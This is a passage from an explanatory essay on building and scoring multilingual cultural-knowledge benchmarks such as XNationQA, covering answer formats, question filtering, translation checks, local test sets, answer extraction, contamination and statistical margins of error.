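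The third grade records something that multiple choice hides, which is whether a model guesses when it doesn't know. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined only 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%. To credit a model for holding back, Wei and colleagues combine the share of all questions it got right (*C*) with the share of attempted questions it got right (*A*):

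F-score = 2*CA* / (*C* + *A*)

Claude's *A* was 44.5%, so its F-score was 35.0, close to GPT-4o's 38.4. The researchers acknowledge that the F-score still rewards some guessing and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

Free-answer questions need more careful wording than multiple-choice ones. SimpleQA's question writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where" and "what year" instead of "when", so that each question had only one acceptable answer. XNationQA's "Where in China is ___ located?" works only because the options show that the answer should be a province. Without them, a model could truthfully answer "in the south-east" or name a city. A free-answer version would need to be worded "In which province of China is ___?"

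Short-answer questions need rules about which answers to accept. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) accepts a range for many numerical answers, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a count of 8,282. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. Under the revised grading instructions, a model also gets no credit if it lists several possible answers without settling on one.

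A program could mark free answers about years in XNationQA by looking for the number. Places would be harder to mark because each province has several spellings in each of seven languages. Multiple choice therefore still takes less work to mark and is more uniform across languages, but models can gain points by guessing. A reasonable compromise is to keep multiple choice for places and ask for years as free answers, which removes the faulty date rule, and to report the two scores separately.

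### Keeping only the questions that models fail

SimpleQA is difficult by design, as its writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Haas and colleagues filtered their questions similarly, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among near-duplicates they preferred questions that all three models had failed, and at the end they dropped questions that all three had answered correctly. Such filtering leaves room for models to improve, but it can be unfair to the models used to do it.

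Models used to filter out easy questions tend to score lower on the questions that remain, because their own answers help decide which ones are dropped. Suppose a panel of eight models tries each question, and the designer drops any that more than half get right. If exactly four of the other seven succeed, the question is dropped only if the eighth model also gets it right. Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a model's own vote can never raise its score if the same answers are used for both filtering and scoring. Using stored results on MMLU, Li found that being on a randomly chosen panel of eight lowered a model's score by 6.48 points on average. With 64 models on the panel, the average drop was 1.03 points.

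The change from SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified roughly fits this pattern. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, while Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.5, even though an earlier Gemini model was also used to choose the questions. Haas and colleagues changed the mix of topics and answer types at the same time, so the filter may not explain all the losses.

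Filtering also affects rankings, mostly among weak models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering with a strong model left all the others with such similar scores that a few questions could change a model's rank. When Li compared 75 models on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, against 16 to 39 for random selections of the same size. Among the models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in a random selection. On XNationQA, such a filter would most distort comparisons between models like Bloomz and Aya.

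A designer can filter questions with different models from the ones under test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept only questions that five open models had all failed, then tested commercial models on them. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and GPT-5 55.8%, so models can still answer questions that another group has failed. The test isn't fully neutral, because Google built it and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and graded the replies, though human annotators checked each reference answer.

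For a test of cultural literacy, the bigger objection is that filtering removes the wrong questions. The facts that nearly every model gets right include many that a whole country shares, such as the year the United States declared independence. The remaining questions are more obscure, like those about the founding dates of Colombian towns in SimpleQA. If a benchmark is meant to cover what a community takes for granted, it should include easy questions, even when they no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

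## Translating the questions or writing them in each language

To test a model in several languages, a designer can translate one set of questions or ask people to write a new set in each language. Translation keeps the questions the same, so if a model can say where the Wuyi Mountains are when asked in English but not when asked in Hindi, the difference must come from its command of Hindi or from a bad translation. Local writers phrase questions naturally and ask about things that people in their country know. But a Hindi set and a German set written this way contain different questions, and one set may be harder.

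Tanwar and colleagues translated the question templates with Google Translate and the names and answer options with GPT-4. They then inserted each name into the blank in the translated template. Parks and monuments share their wordings, so each language needed only 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 templates and 1,760 names instead of 7,040 separate sentences.

Filling in a template can produce ungrammatical sentences. In Russian, the verb in "When was ___ born?" has one ending for a man and another for a woman, so a single template can't fit both Olaf Scholz and Angela Merkel. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) found similar mismatches in existing translations of popular benchmarks, where the questions and answer options were translated separately. In a fill-in-the-blank question, an adjective's ending may agree with only one option and so reveal the answer. XNationQA's options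 are years and places, so its grammar is unlikely to reveal answers, but some of its sentences may well be awkward.

### Three checks on the translations

Tanwar and colleagues checked the translations in three ways. They measured how similar each translated question was to the English one. They also drew 1,000 questions at random in each language, translated them back into English and had a person rate them.

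| Language | Embedding similarity (0 to 1) | Back-translation BLEU (0 to 100) | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.94 | 50.80 | 4.85 |
| Spanish | 0.94 | 67.45 | 4.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 68.48 | 4.57 |
| Japanese | 0.87 | 52.30 | 4.50 |
| Chinese | 0.87 | 45.64 | 4.41 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 43.80 | 4.25 |
| Average | 0.89 | 54.74 | 4.55 |

For embedding similarity, a program turns each sentence into a long list of numbers (an embedding), so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists in any language. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

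similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Tanwar and colleagues report an average of 0.89 but give nothing to compare it with. Questions from the same template differ only in the name, so a Hindi question about the wrong park might score nearly as high as one about the right park. A useful baseline would be the similarity between each English question and the translation of a different question from the same template.

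BLEU compares the back-translated question with the original English. It counts how many of the single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs in the back-translation also appear in the original, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares, and *b* is a penalty for a back-translation that is shorter than the original. Suppose that "Where in China is Wuyi Mountains National Park located?" comes back from Chinese as "Where in China is Wuyishan National Park located?", which is correct because Wuyishan is the Chinese name of the mountains. The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, the penalty is 0.88, and BLEU is 44. If the question came back with "Wuling Mountains", a different range further west, BLEU would be 60. The wrong park scores higher because "Wuling Mountains" has the same number of words as the original name.

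Back-translation does catch translations that have gone completely wrong. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, back-translated 228 questions from the Chinese version of MMLU, which covers 57 exam subjects, and set aside those with a BLEU below 30. Two of these, scoring about 4 and 2.5, were entirely different questions from their English counterparts. The average BLEU in their sample was 57, close to XNationQA's.

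The human raters were six university students, one per language, who were native speakers or had passed a proficiency test. They scored each question for grammar, fluency and cohesion. A 5 meant natural language without errors, and a 4 meant small mistakes that didn't affect understanding. No question scored below 4. The guidelines didn't cover whether the question meant the same as the English one, or whether the name was right. Because each language had only one rater, Russian's lower scores compared with German's could be due to worse translations or a stricter rater.

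The raters also never saw about half of the names used in a sentence. Each name appears in four questions per language, and the raters saw 1,000 of 7,040 questions, so each name had about a 46% chance of being seen at least once.

The checks rank the translations differently. Hindi has the highest BLEU score but ties for the lowest similarity score, while Russian is third for similarity and last on the other two checks.

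### Names of places, people and wars

Some wrong names would pass all three checks. In the Northwest Indian War, the United States fought Native American nations in the late eighteenth century. English uses "Indian" for both Native Americans and people from India, but Russian has two adjectives that differ by one letter, *indeyskiy* for the first and *indiyskiy* for the second. If the software used *indiyskiy*, the question would be about a war involving India. It would still be grammatical and fluent, the back-translation would still contain "Indian", and the embedding would probably change very little.

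Answer options can be mistranslated in the same way. Georgia, a possible wrong option in a question about an American park, is *Dzhordzhiya* in Russian when it means the state and *Gruziya* when it means the country. Conventions for translating place names also differ between languages. Chinese writers usually translate the meaning of Big Bend National Park in Texas, while Japanese writers copy its sound. A program that follows the wrong convention will produce a readable name that nobody uses. Names of people can be ambiguous when the program has only the English spelling. The surname Li is written with one Chinese character for Li Peng, a premier in the 1990s, and another for Li Yuanhong, a president of the early republic.

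Such mistakes occur in published benchmarks. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found one in the Icelandic version of Belebele, a reading test. The options in a multiple-choice question were all countries or other political entities, but the correct answer, Turkey, had been translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Belebele's creators say that fluent translators did the work without machine translation, but Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that a fluent speaker could have made this mistake. In a machine-translated set of science questions, Louis Pasteur had become "Louis Guðmundsson". The software had apparently replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, which makes sense for invented people in maths problems but not for historical figures.

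Questions can be rated highly for fluency and still be poor. MultiWikiQA includes questions that a model wrote from Icelandic Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers rated a sample of them 2.68 out of 3 for fluency on average, but when Ingimundarson and colleagues checked 250 of the questions, they judged fewer than half to be free of errors. One was about the parents of a man who didn't appear in the source article.

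In XNationQA, a wrong name affects all four wordings of a question. If a model doesn't recognise the name and guesses, the expected loss is

loss = share of unrecognisable names × (score on the other questions − 25)

If a model scores 80% when the names are right, unrecognisable names in 10% of questions would lower its score by 5.5 points. They would have to be much more common to explain the largest differences between languages. GPT-4 scored 97% on parks in English and 60% in Chinese, so about half of the Chinese names would have to be unrecognisable. This is possible, because nearly half of the parks are in India, and many of the smaller ones probably have no established Chinese name, in which case GPT-4 had to invent one.

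### How many points translation errors cost

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much translation errors lower scores. The questions came from MMLU, from a school science test and from a set of maths problems, and the commercial program DeepL had translated them into European languages. In one Danish question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In French, the answer "Wrong" in a question about morality became "Faux", which means factually false.

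Four language models marked the errors. The researchers compared their marks with those of professional translators on 225 items, using a score in which 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 reached 0.55 and the others 0.23 or less, so the marks are rough. The researchers then recorded whether each of eight models answered each question correctly in English and in translation, which gave 4,993 translated answers, and fitted a formula for the chance of a correct one:

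P(correct in translation) = σ(β₁*T* + β₂*S* + β₃*E* + *C*)

*T* is 1 if the translation contains an error, *S* is 1 if the English original was already faulty, and *E* is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. *C* adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

A translation error was associated with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 points, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. These drops apply only to questions with an error, and GPT-5.2 marked errors in 63% of cases, so the loss on the whole test was about 0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points. This is a correlation, and the errors may not have caused the full drop, since long or complicated questions may be both harder to translate and harder to answer in another language.

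Thellmann and colleagues also used the formula to predict each model's score without translation errors, and the ranking of the eight models barely changed. But the formula applies the same penalty, β₁, to every model, so removing it raises all the scores by a similar amount and could hardly have changed the ranking. Bijl de Vroe and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine translations of a science test into Finnish. Larger models generally outscored smaller ones in both versions, but models with and without instruction training swapped ranks depending on the translation.

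Even if translation errors don't change the ranking of models, they matter for XNationQA because it also compares languages. Translation doesn't lower scores in English, but it may lower them by a few points in each of the other six languages, which would look like weaker knowledge. Each faulty question could also lower scores more than in MMLU, because a reader can often work out what a badly translated exam question meant, but a question about a birth year is useless if the name is wrong.

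### Evidence from Chinese and Icelandic

A translated test can also be too easy. Translations often keep English word order and phrasing, which might help a model trained mostly on English score higher than it would on natural Chinese. Lin and colleagues call this inflation the "translation tax" and looked for it in several ways.

Three OpenAI models first answered the original English questions and the same questions after they had been translated into Chinese and back. The models scored 2.2 points higher on the originals (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned no readable answer, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Translating the questions twice adds errors, so even this small gap isn't clearly due to traces of English.

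Lin and colleagues then compared scores on the Chinese translation of MMLU with scores on 545 questions from Chinese exams. The OpenAI models' scores differed by less than 3 points. DeepSeek's chat model did 7.8 points worse on the translated test and Qwen-max 12.5 points worse, but GLM-4.5, also a Chinese model, did 4 points better. The two tests cover different subjects, so the gaps may come from the content as much as the language.

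Their closest comparison used 119 translated questions that a model had rewritten in more natural Chinese without changing the content. Five models gained 2.5 points on average, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. They gained 10.3 points on questions that the translation seemed to have made harder and lost 1.5 points on those it seemed not to have affected. The way the researchers grouped the questions exaggerates this contrast. They put a question in the first group if the OpenAI models all answered the English version correctly and at least one failed in Chinese. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, which a second attempt would correct under any wording. The OpenAI models had answered every question in the other group correctly in both languages, so their scores on those questions could only fall.

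For Chinese, then, the effects of translation appear to be a few points in either direction. Icelandic, with far less text for translation software to learn from, is worse off. Ingimundarson and colleagues examined samples from 12 benchmarks in use for Icelandic. Three of them, all trained in linguistics, labelled each question as valid, flawed or severely flawed:

- In a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, which asks models to finish short stories, they found no valid question among 250.
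- In machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% of 28 questions were valid.
- Two machine translations of the same science test had 20% and 55% valid questions.
- In WinoGrande, a test that people had translated and adapted, no question was severely flawed.

The annotators knew which sets came from machines, and this may have influenced them. They also agreed poorly on some sets. The effect of the flaws on models' scores wasn't measured, but a set with no valid questions is unusable even if its flaws don't change the models' ranking.

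The quality of a machine translation also depends on how the designer uses the software. Yukhymenko and colleagues gave a model each question together with its options, asked for several translations, and had the model rank them when listed in different orders and then correct the best one. For MMLU in Ukrainian, another model rated their version better in 8,750 cases and an existing translation better in 2,016, with 3,276 ties. Averaged over the languages tested, mid-sized models scored 0.9 points higher on the new MMLU translations and 3.4 points higher on the new WinoGrande translations. Grammatical clues to the answer also raise scores, so these gains don't prove that the translations were better, though the researchers had tried to remove such clues. Asking the model only to check its own work didn't help. For Bulgarian WinoGrande, a professional translation still gave better results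 than the automatic one.

### Translated questions and foreign content

Even a perfect translation of a question about America tests knowledge of America. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, ranging from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science and maths. Of the questions that required such knowledge, 64.5% needed regional knowledge of North America and another 20.4% needed knowledge of Europe.

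Singh and colleagues produced versions of MMLU in 42 languages, using professional translators for some, volunteers for others and software for the rest. They kept the American content but labelled the questions that depend on culture, so that users can report two scores. The ranking of 14 models changed more on the culture-dependent questions. They report an average shift of 7.3 positions, against 3.7 on the other questions, but these are totals for all 14 models, so a typical model moved by about half a place. None moved more than three places in the human-translated languages. Part of the change may have little to do with culture. There are only about 800 culture-dependent questions, which makes rankings less stable, and very few of them are about science, so models that are strong in science lose their advantage.

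*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) reports that MKQA excludes questions that depend on geography. This makes the test fairer to translate but useless for measuring cultural literacy. XNationQA instead asks about all nine countries in every language, so only 7% of its German questions are about Germany. This design is good for comparing languages, but a high score in German is weak evidence of knowledge of Germany unless the designer scores the questions about Germany separately.

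### "Gold vs. Translation"

Translated tests are cheap to produce, so it matters whether they can replace local ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) compared the two in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The study tested 29 models, ranging from under 1.7 billion parameters to 70 billion or more, on a DeepL translation of MMLU in each language and on local tests from six sources. This made seven pairings of translated and local tests, because one source, INCLUDE, supplied both an Estonian and a Lithuanian set.

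The researchers first asked whether the translated and the local test rank the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which, ignoring ties, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The 29 models form 406 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that the two tests rank about 22 of them in opposite order, and a tau of 0.51 means about 100.

Two tests can agree just because strong models do well on everything, so the researchers also asked whether the translated score adds information. They predicted each model's local score from its size and its score on Belebele in the same language, which served as a measure of reading ability. Then they added the translated score:

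local score = *a* + *b*₁ log(size) + *b*₂ (reading score) + *b*₃ (translated MMLU score)

The increase in R², the share of the differences between models that the formula explains, measures the translated test's contribution. The researchers called the contribution robust if it was statistically significant, resampling the models gave a range for *b*₃ that excluded zero, and the effect remained after removing any one of 17 model families. They called it marginal if it was significant but failed one of the other conditions, and null if it was not significant and the range included zero.

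| Local test | Questions | Ranking agreement (τ) | Added R² | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish exams (Skolprov) | 545 | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 534 | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 3,600 | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship test | 668 | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 224 | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
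| SwedishFacts | 1,292 | 0.51 | 0.035 | Null |

The translated test works best where the subjects overlap. Most of Skolprov comes from licensing exams for doctors, dentists and other health professions and from a maths and physics test, and MMLU also covers medicine, maths and physics. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* describes SwedishFacts, which asks about people and events in Sweden. MMLU has almost nothing on these, and the translated score added no significant predictive value (*p* = 0.24).

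The low agreement for SwedishFacts could come from its format, its Swedish content or both. Models write their own answers in SwedishFacts, while the other six tests, like MMLU, are multiple choice, and models often recognise answers that they can't produce. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. Adding answer options to the SwedishFacts questions and running the same models again would test this directly.

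The Danish citizenship test gives some evidence about the effect of content alone, since it is multiple choice and about 95% of its questions depend on local knowledge. The translated MMLU adds very little there, and the gain disappears without the Llama, Qwen or Cohere models. But its contribution is robust for the Norwegian quiz, which also has plenty of local content, so local content doesn't always make a translated test a poor substitute.

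A null result also doesn't prove that the translated score is worthless. The added R² for SwedishFacts is larger than for the Danish test or the Estonian exams, but with only 29 models its range runs from 0 to 0.163. For the Estonian exams, size and reading ability already explained 95% of the differences between models, which left little for the translated score to explain. When the researchers also controlled for the English MMLU score, the SwedishFacts result was still not significant (*p* = 0.09), but the range for *b*₃ no longer included zero. The safest reading is that a translated general test ranks models roughly as a local exam would, but isn't a reliable measure of knowledge about one country.

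### How people make local tests

Existing exams are the easiest source of local questions. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected exam questions in 44 languages with the help of more than 40 contributors. The Chinese part has questions on 57 topics. Teachers and examiners wrote the questions for people in the country, so the language is natural, and the exams come with answers.

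Citizenship tests are even closer to what Hirsch had in mind, because a government has decided what a newcomer should know. The Danish set takes its questions on society, history and democratic values from the official exams for citizenship and residence permits. The questions cover what officials consider essential, though, and many people born in Denmark might fail some of them.

Other benchmarks take their questions from people rather than exams. *NativQA* (Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues, 2025) presents about 64,000 question-answer pairs in seven languages, built from the queries of native speakers in nine regions and covering 18 topics. These queries show what people want to know, which is not necessarily knowledge they already share. For IndQA, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark about India, local experts wrote the questions in Indian languages and listed the criteria for a good answer.

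Questions that local people write are not always about local things. Thellmann and colleagues took 100 questions from the local tests in each language and asked three professional annotators to judge each one. The number that needed no cultural, regional or dialect knowledge was 77 for Estonian, 45 for Swedish, 34 for Lithuanian, 23 for Norwegian and 4 for Danish. A physics exam in Estonian still tests physics, so a designer who wants to measure cultural literacy has to select questions from local exams. The annotators didn't always agree on what counts as local. For Norwegian, all three gave the same answer on only 65% of questions.

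*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) makes this selection easier because it labels each of its more than 220,000 questions, in 91 languages from 86 countries, by the type of knowledge it needs. The answer may be the same everywhere, vary by country, be a widely documented fact about a place, or depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources. XNationQA's questions about parks, monuments, leaders and wars mostly ask for widely documented facts. The leading models generally did worse on knowledge from local sources, so a high score on XNationQA probably overstates what a model knows of a country's less documented culture.

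### Using both

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) makes locally written question sets easier to compare across languages. It contains 500 locally relevant questions for each of 31 languages, including English. Human translators put the questions from the 30 other languages into English, and the English questions into those 30 languages.

These versions separate two effects. If a model answers a Japanese question correctly in English but not in Japanese, it has learned the fact but can't retrieve it in Japanese. If it fails in both, it probably hasn't learned the fact. Comparing the Japanese questions with English ones translated into Japanese shows how much the choice of content matters. For the best models, that choice could change a score by more than 20 points. This is a maximum, not an average, but it is far more than the roughly 4 points that Thellmann and colleagues attribute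 to translation errors.

XNationQA could adopt the same design with modest effort. The 1,760 translated facts would remain the common core for comparing languages, and a few hundred questions from local writers in each country, with English translations, would show what the core misses. The core also needs better translations of names. UNESCO and national park services publish official names in several languages, and Wikidata has labels for many of the rest. GPT-4 would then have to translate only the remaining names, which would be marked so that a person can check them first.

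A reviewer in each language should check every name against the original entity instead of rating fluency. That means 1,760 names, fewer than twice the 1,000 whole questions that each student rated. The reviewer should also see a line about the entity, such as "war between the United States and Native American nations, 1786 to 1795", because they can't tell from the name alone that the software chose the wrong meaning of "Indian". Where a place has no established name in a language, the designer can print the original name in brackets after the translated one. This helps a model identify the place but also lets it rely on its English, so the designer should report the scores for those questions separately.

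## Running the test and reading the scores

Each XNationQA prompt contains one question, its four options and the word "Answer:". A program compares the model's reply with the answer key. Tanwar and colleagues gave each model all four wordings, except GPT-4, which got only one per entity to save money. How the tester limits, reads and counts the replies can change a score by tens of points even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

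### From the reply to the mark

The tester sets a maximum length for replies, and a low limit can cut a model off before it reaches an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, 1,319 school maths problems under several limits. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens (words or parts of words) and 93.18% with 1,024. When Verma switched on its step-by-step reasoning with a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up the whole allowance, and the score was 8.4%.

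A program then has to find the answer in the reply. Verma scored the same saved replies from Qwen3-8B with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. Looking for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.59%, because this rule often picked up a number from the middle of the reasoning.

Multiple-choice answers can also be scored wrongly. If the program only checks whether the reply contains the right place, a model that repeats all four options always gets the point. If the program requires an exact match, it marks "Fujian Province" wrong when the listed answer is "Fujian". *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes a rule that counted the "C" in a unit of measurement as option C. Tanwar and colleagues say only that they matched the output with the correct answer, and don't give the rule or the length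 limit.

Instead of reading replies, testers can have software calculate the probability a model assigns to each option and take the most probable one. Mosolova and Seddah (2026) marked 30 open models this way on four-option quiz questions in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. But the method can fail badly with some models. Verma found that Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% on a sample of MMLU when it wrote its answers, and 21.1% when software read the probability of each answer letter at the start of a chat reply. The two methods differed by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no single correction works for every model. A tester can run both methods on a small sample and read the replies where the two results disagree.

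A score far below the 25% chance level suggests that something went wrong. Qwen3-14B, which Tanwar and colleagues added in an appendix, scored 3.75% on leaders in Japanese. If its readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, the program found an answer in at most 15% of the replies (3.75 / 25).

A model can also score below 25% because of a habit in how it picks answers. Under XNationQA's rule for wrong years, the right year is the earliest option only when all three wrong years fall after it, which happens (1/2)³ = 12.5% of the time. A model that always picks the earliest year would therefore score about 12.5%. This habit could explain Qwen3-8B's 12% on leaders in English, but not a score of 3.75%.

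### Refusals

Some models decline to answer when they are unsure. The research group Epoch AI runs its own copy of SimpleQA Verified, the short-answer test by Haas and colleagues. In its runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

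Models may refuse less often when they can see four options, but Tanwar and colleagues give no figures for refusals. If the program counts a refusal as wrong, a model that refuses scores on average a quarter of a point less per refused question than one that guesses at random. A model that refuses when unsure can therefore score below one with the same knowledge that guesses. The simplest approach for a multiple-choice test is to instruct every model to pick an option, then report how many still refuse.

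### Wikipedia, leaked questions and web search

A recall test measures what a model has retained from its training text. A model that learned from Wikipedia that Olaf Scholz was born in 1958 has the kind of knowledge the test is meant to detect. Contamination occurs when the training text includes the test's own questions and answers.

Contamination matters because the 1,760 entities represent many others. A model that has learned about Chinese parks from encyclopaedias can probably place parks that the test leaves out, but one that has memorised the test may not be able to, so its score overstates what it knows. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) point out in *Beyond Questions* that researchers usually publish their answer keys so that others can repeat the work, which lets developers collect them as training data. XNationQA is also on a public website. The eight main models came out before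 it was published in 2025, but newer ones may have trained on it.

Mosolova and Seddah checked for contamination by searching 20 terabytes of web text for the name of the site that supplied their quiz questions, and found only 214 mentions. This is weak evidence against contamination, because copies of the questions may not name the site, and outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models.

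A tester can check whether a model has memorised the benchmark by writing new questions about comparable entities. XNationQA omits more than half of Spain's World Heritage Sites, so the missing sites could serve as a control. If a model scores much higher on the included sites than on equally famous omitted ones, the test was probably in its training data. Changing the wrong options, as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) recommends, exposes lucky guesses, but a model that has memorised "Fujian" from the answer key will still choose it.

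Giordano and Razniewski ask a model for every fact it knows about each of 10,000 entities from Wikipedia, instead of using fixed questions. They also ask about 100 invented entities, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the model should give no facts. Another model then compares the tested model's statements with Wikipedia and other web pages. This test has no short answer key for models to memorise, but the marking is less reliable, since the judging model agreed with people only about 80% of the time. A model may also know facts that it doesn't list.

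With web search on, the test measures whether a model can find facts, and the model might even find XNationQA's answer key. Finding facts may be the more useful ability for someone choosing an assistant, but cultural literacy concerns what a reader knows without looking it up. To measure recall, a tester has to turn search off and check that the model can't reach the web another way.

Scores with and without search are also hard to compare. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search on the FACTS tests. The two tests appear to use different questions, so the difference doesn't measure how much search helped. To measure that, a tester would have to run the same questions with and without search.

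### XNationQA's scores by topic

Tanwar and colleagues' main results, averaged over the seven languages, are:

| Model | Monuments (%) | Parks (%) | Wars (%) | Leaders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 55 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 66 | 59 | 57 | 61 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 63 | 58 | 59 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 47 | 40 | 29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 55 | 46 | 36 | 30 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50 | 44 | 40 | 31 |
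| Aya | 46 | 38 | 27 | 22 |
| Bloomz | 36 | 32 | 31 | 24 |

These models date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures are history and don't show what current models know.

GPT-4's published Russian score on monuments, 92.02%, is probably a misprint. It doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 281, and with it GPT-4's seven monument scores average 92%, while the published average is 89.88%. A Russian score of 225 out of 281, or 80.07%, would give exactly the published average.

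Most of the models did better on places than on years, but this doesn't prove that GPT-4 knew less about leaders than about monuments. The wrong years are all close to the right one, while the wrong places can be anywhere in the country, so a rough idea of the answer helps more with places.

To compare topics fairly, a designer has to vary the wrong options while keeping the fact being tested the same. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) does this with photographs of heritage sites in the Philippines. In the easy version of a question, the wrong options come from other categories, so a church might appear beside a bridge and a fort. In the hard version, all four options are from the same category. The seven models tested scored lower on the hard version. XNationQA could do the same, with wrong years either 5 or 30 years from the correct one and wrong provinces either neighbouring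 or distant. If GPT-4's scores on leaders and monuments were close when both had distant options, the current gap between them would come mostly from the options.

### Correcting for guessing

If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, a tester can convert its score into the share of answers it knows:

share known = (score − 25) / 75

After correcting for guessing, GPT-4's score of 62.33% on leaders in English becomes about 50% (37.33 / 75). Its averages on the four topics fall from 90%, 85%, 65% and 55% to about 87%, 80%, 54% and 40%. The correction doesn't change the order of the models, but it makes every gap a third wider. Bloomz's corrected score on leaders is −1%, which in practice means no detectable knowledge.

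If a model refuses some questions, the formula subtracts too much, because the model didn't guess at those. The tester can instead subtract a third of the wrong answers from the right ones, leaving out the refusals:

share known = share right − (share wrong) / 3

GPT-4 got 62.33% of the answers right and 37.67% wrong. Subtracting a third of the wrong percentage from the right percentage gives a score of about 50%. If 30% of its replies had been refusals and only 7.67% wrong answers, the score would be about 60%.

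Both formulas assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If GPT-4 could always rule out two of the four years, its guesses would be right half the time, and a score of 62.33% would mean that it knew only about 25% of the answers. A corrected score is therefore a rough estimate, and testers should publish it beside the raw score.

### Margins of error

A score based on few questions depends heavily on which questions the designer happened to include. The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* separate questions is

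margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

XNationQA has 300 leaders from nine countries, about 33 each on average. For a score of 55% on 33 leaders, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 33) ≈ 0.17, or 17 points either way. A model that scores 55% on one country's leaders and 70% on another's may therefore know both equally well. The lists vary in length, so at the same score the margin is about 12 points for Mexico's 64 leaders and 28 points for China's 12. For all 300 leaders together, it is about 6 points.

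This margin is calculated as if the leaders were a sample from a larger pool of similar facts, which doesn't quite fit the United States, where the list includes every president. But even with a complete list, guessing makes the score depend partly on luck. If a model knows 13 of 33 answers (about 40%) and guesses the other 20, chance can move its score by about 11 percentage points either way.

The four wordings of a question do not make the sample four times larger. If a tester counted 33 leaders in four wordings as 132 separate questions, the margin would appear to be 8.5 points. But a model that knows when Scholz was born will usually get all four right, and a model that doesn't may get all four wrong. The effective number of questions is

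*n* effective = 4*n* / (1 + 3*r*)

where *r* is the correlation between a model's results on two wordings of the same question. If *r* is 1, the four wordings count as one, and the margin is still 17 points. If *r* is 0.7, the 132 questions are worth about 43, and the margin is 15.

The correlation is unlikely to be perfect. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of models always chose the same answer when the researchers paraphrased a question.

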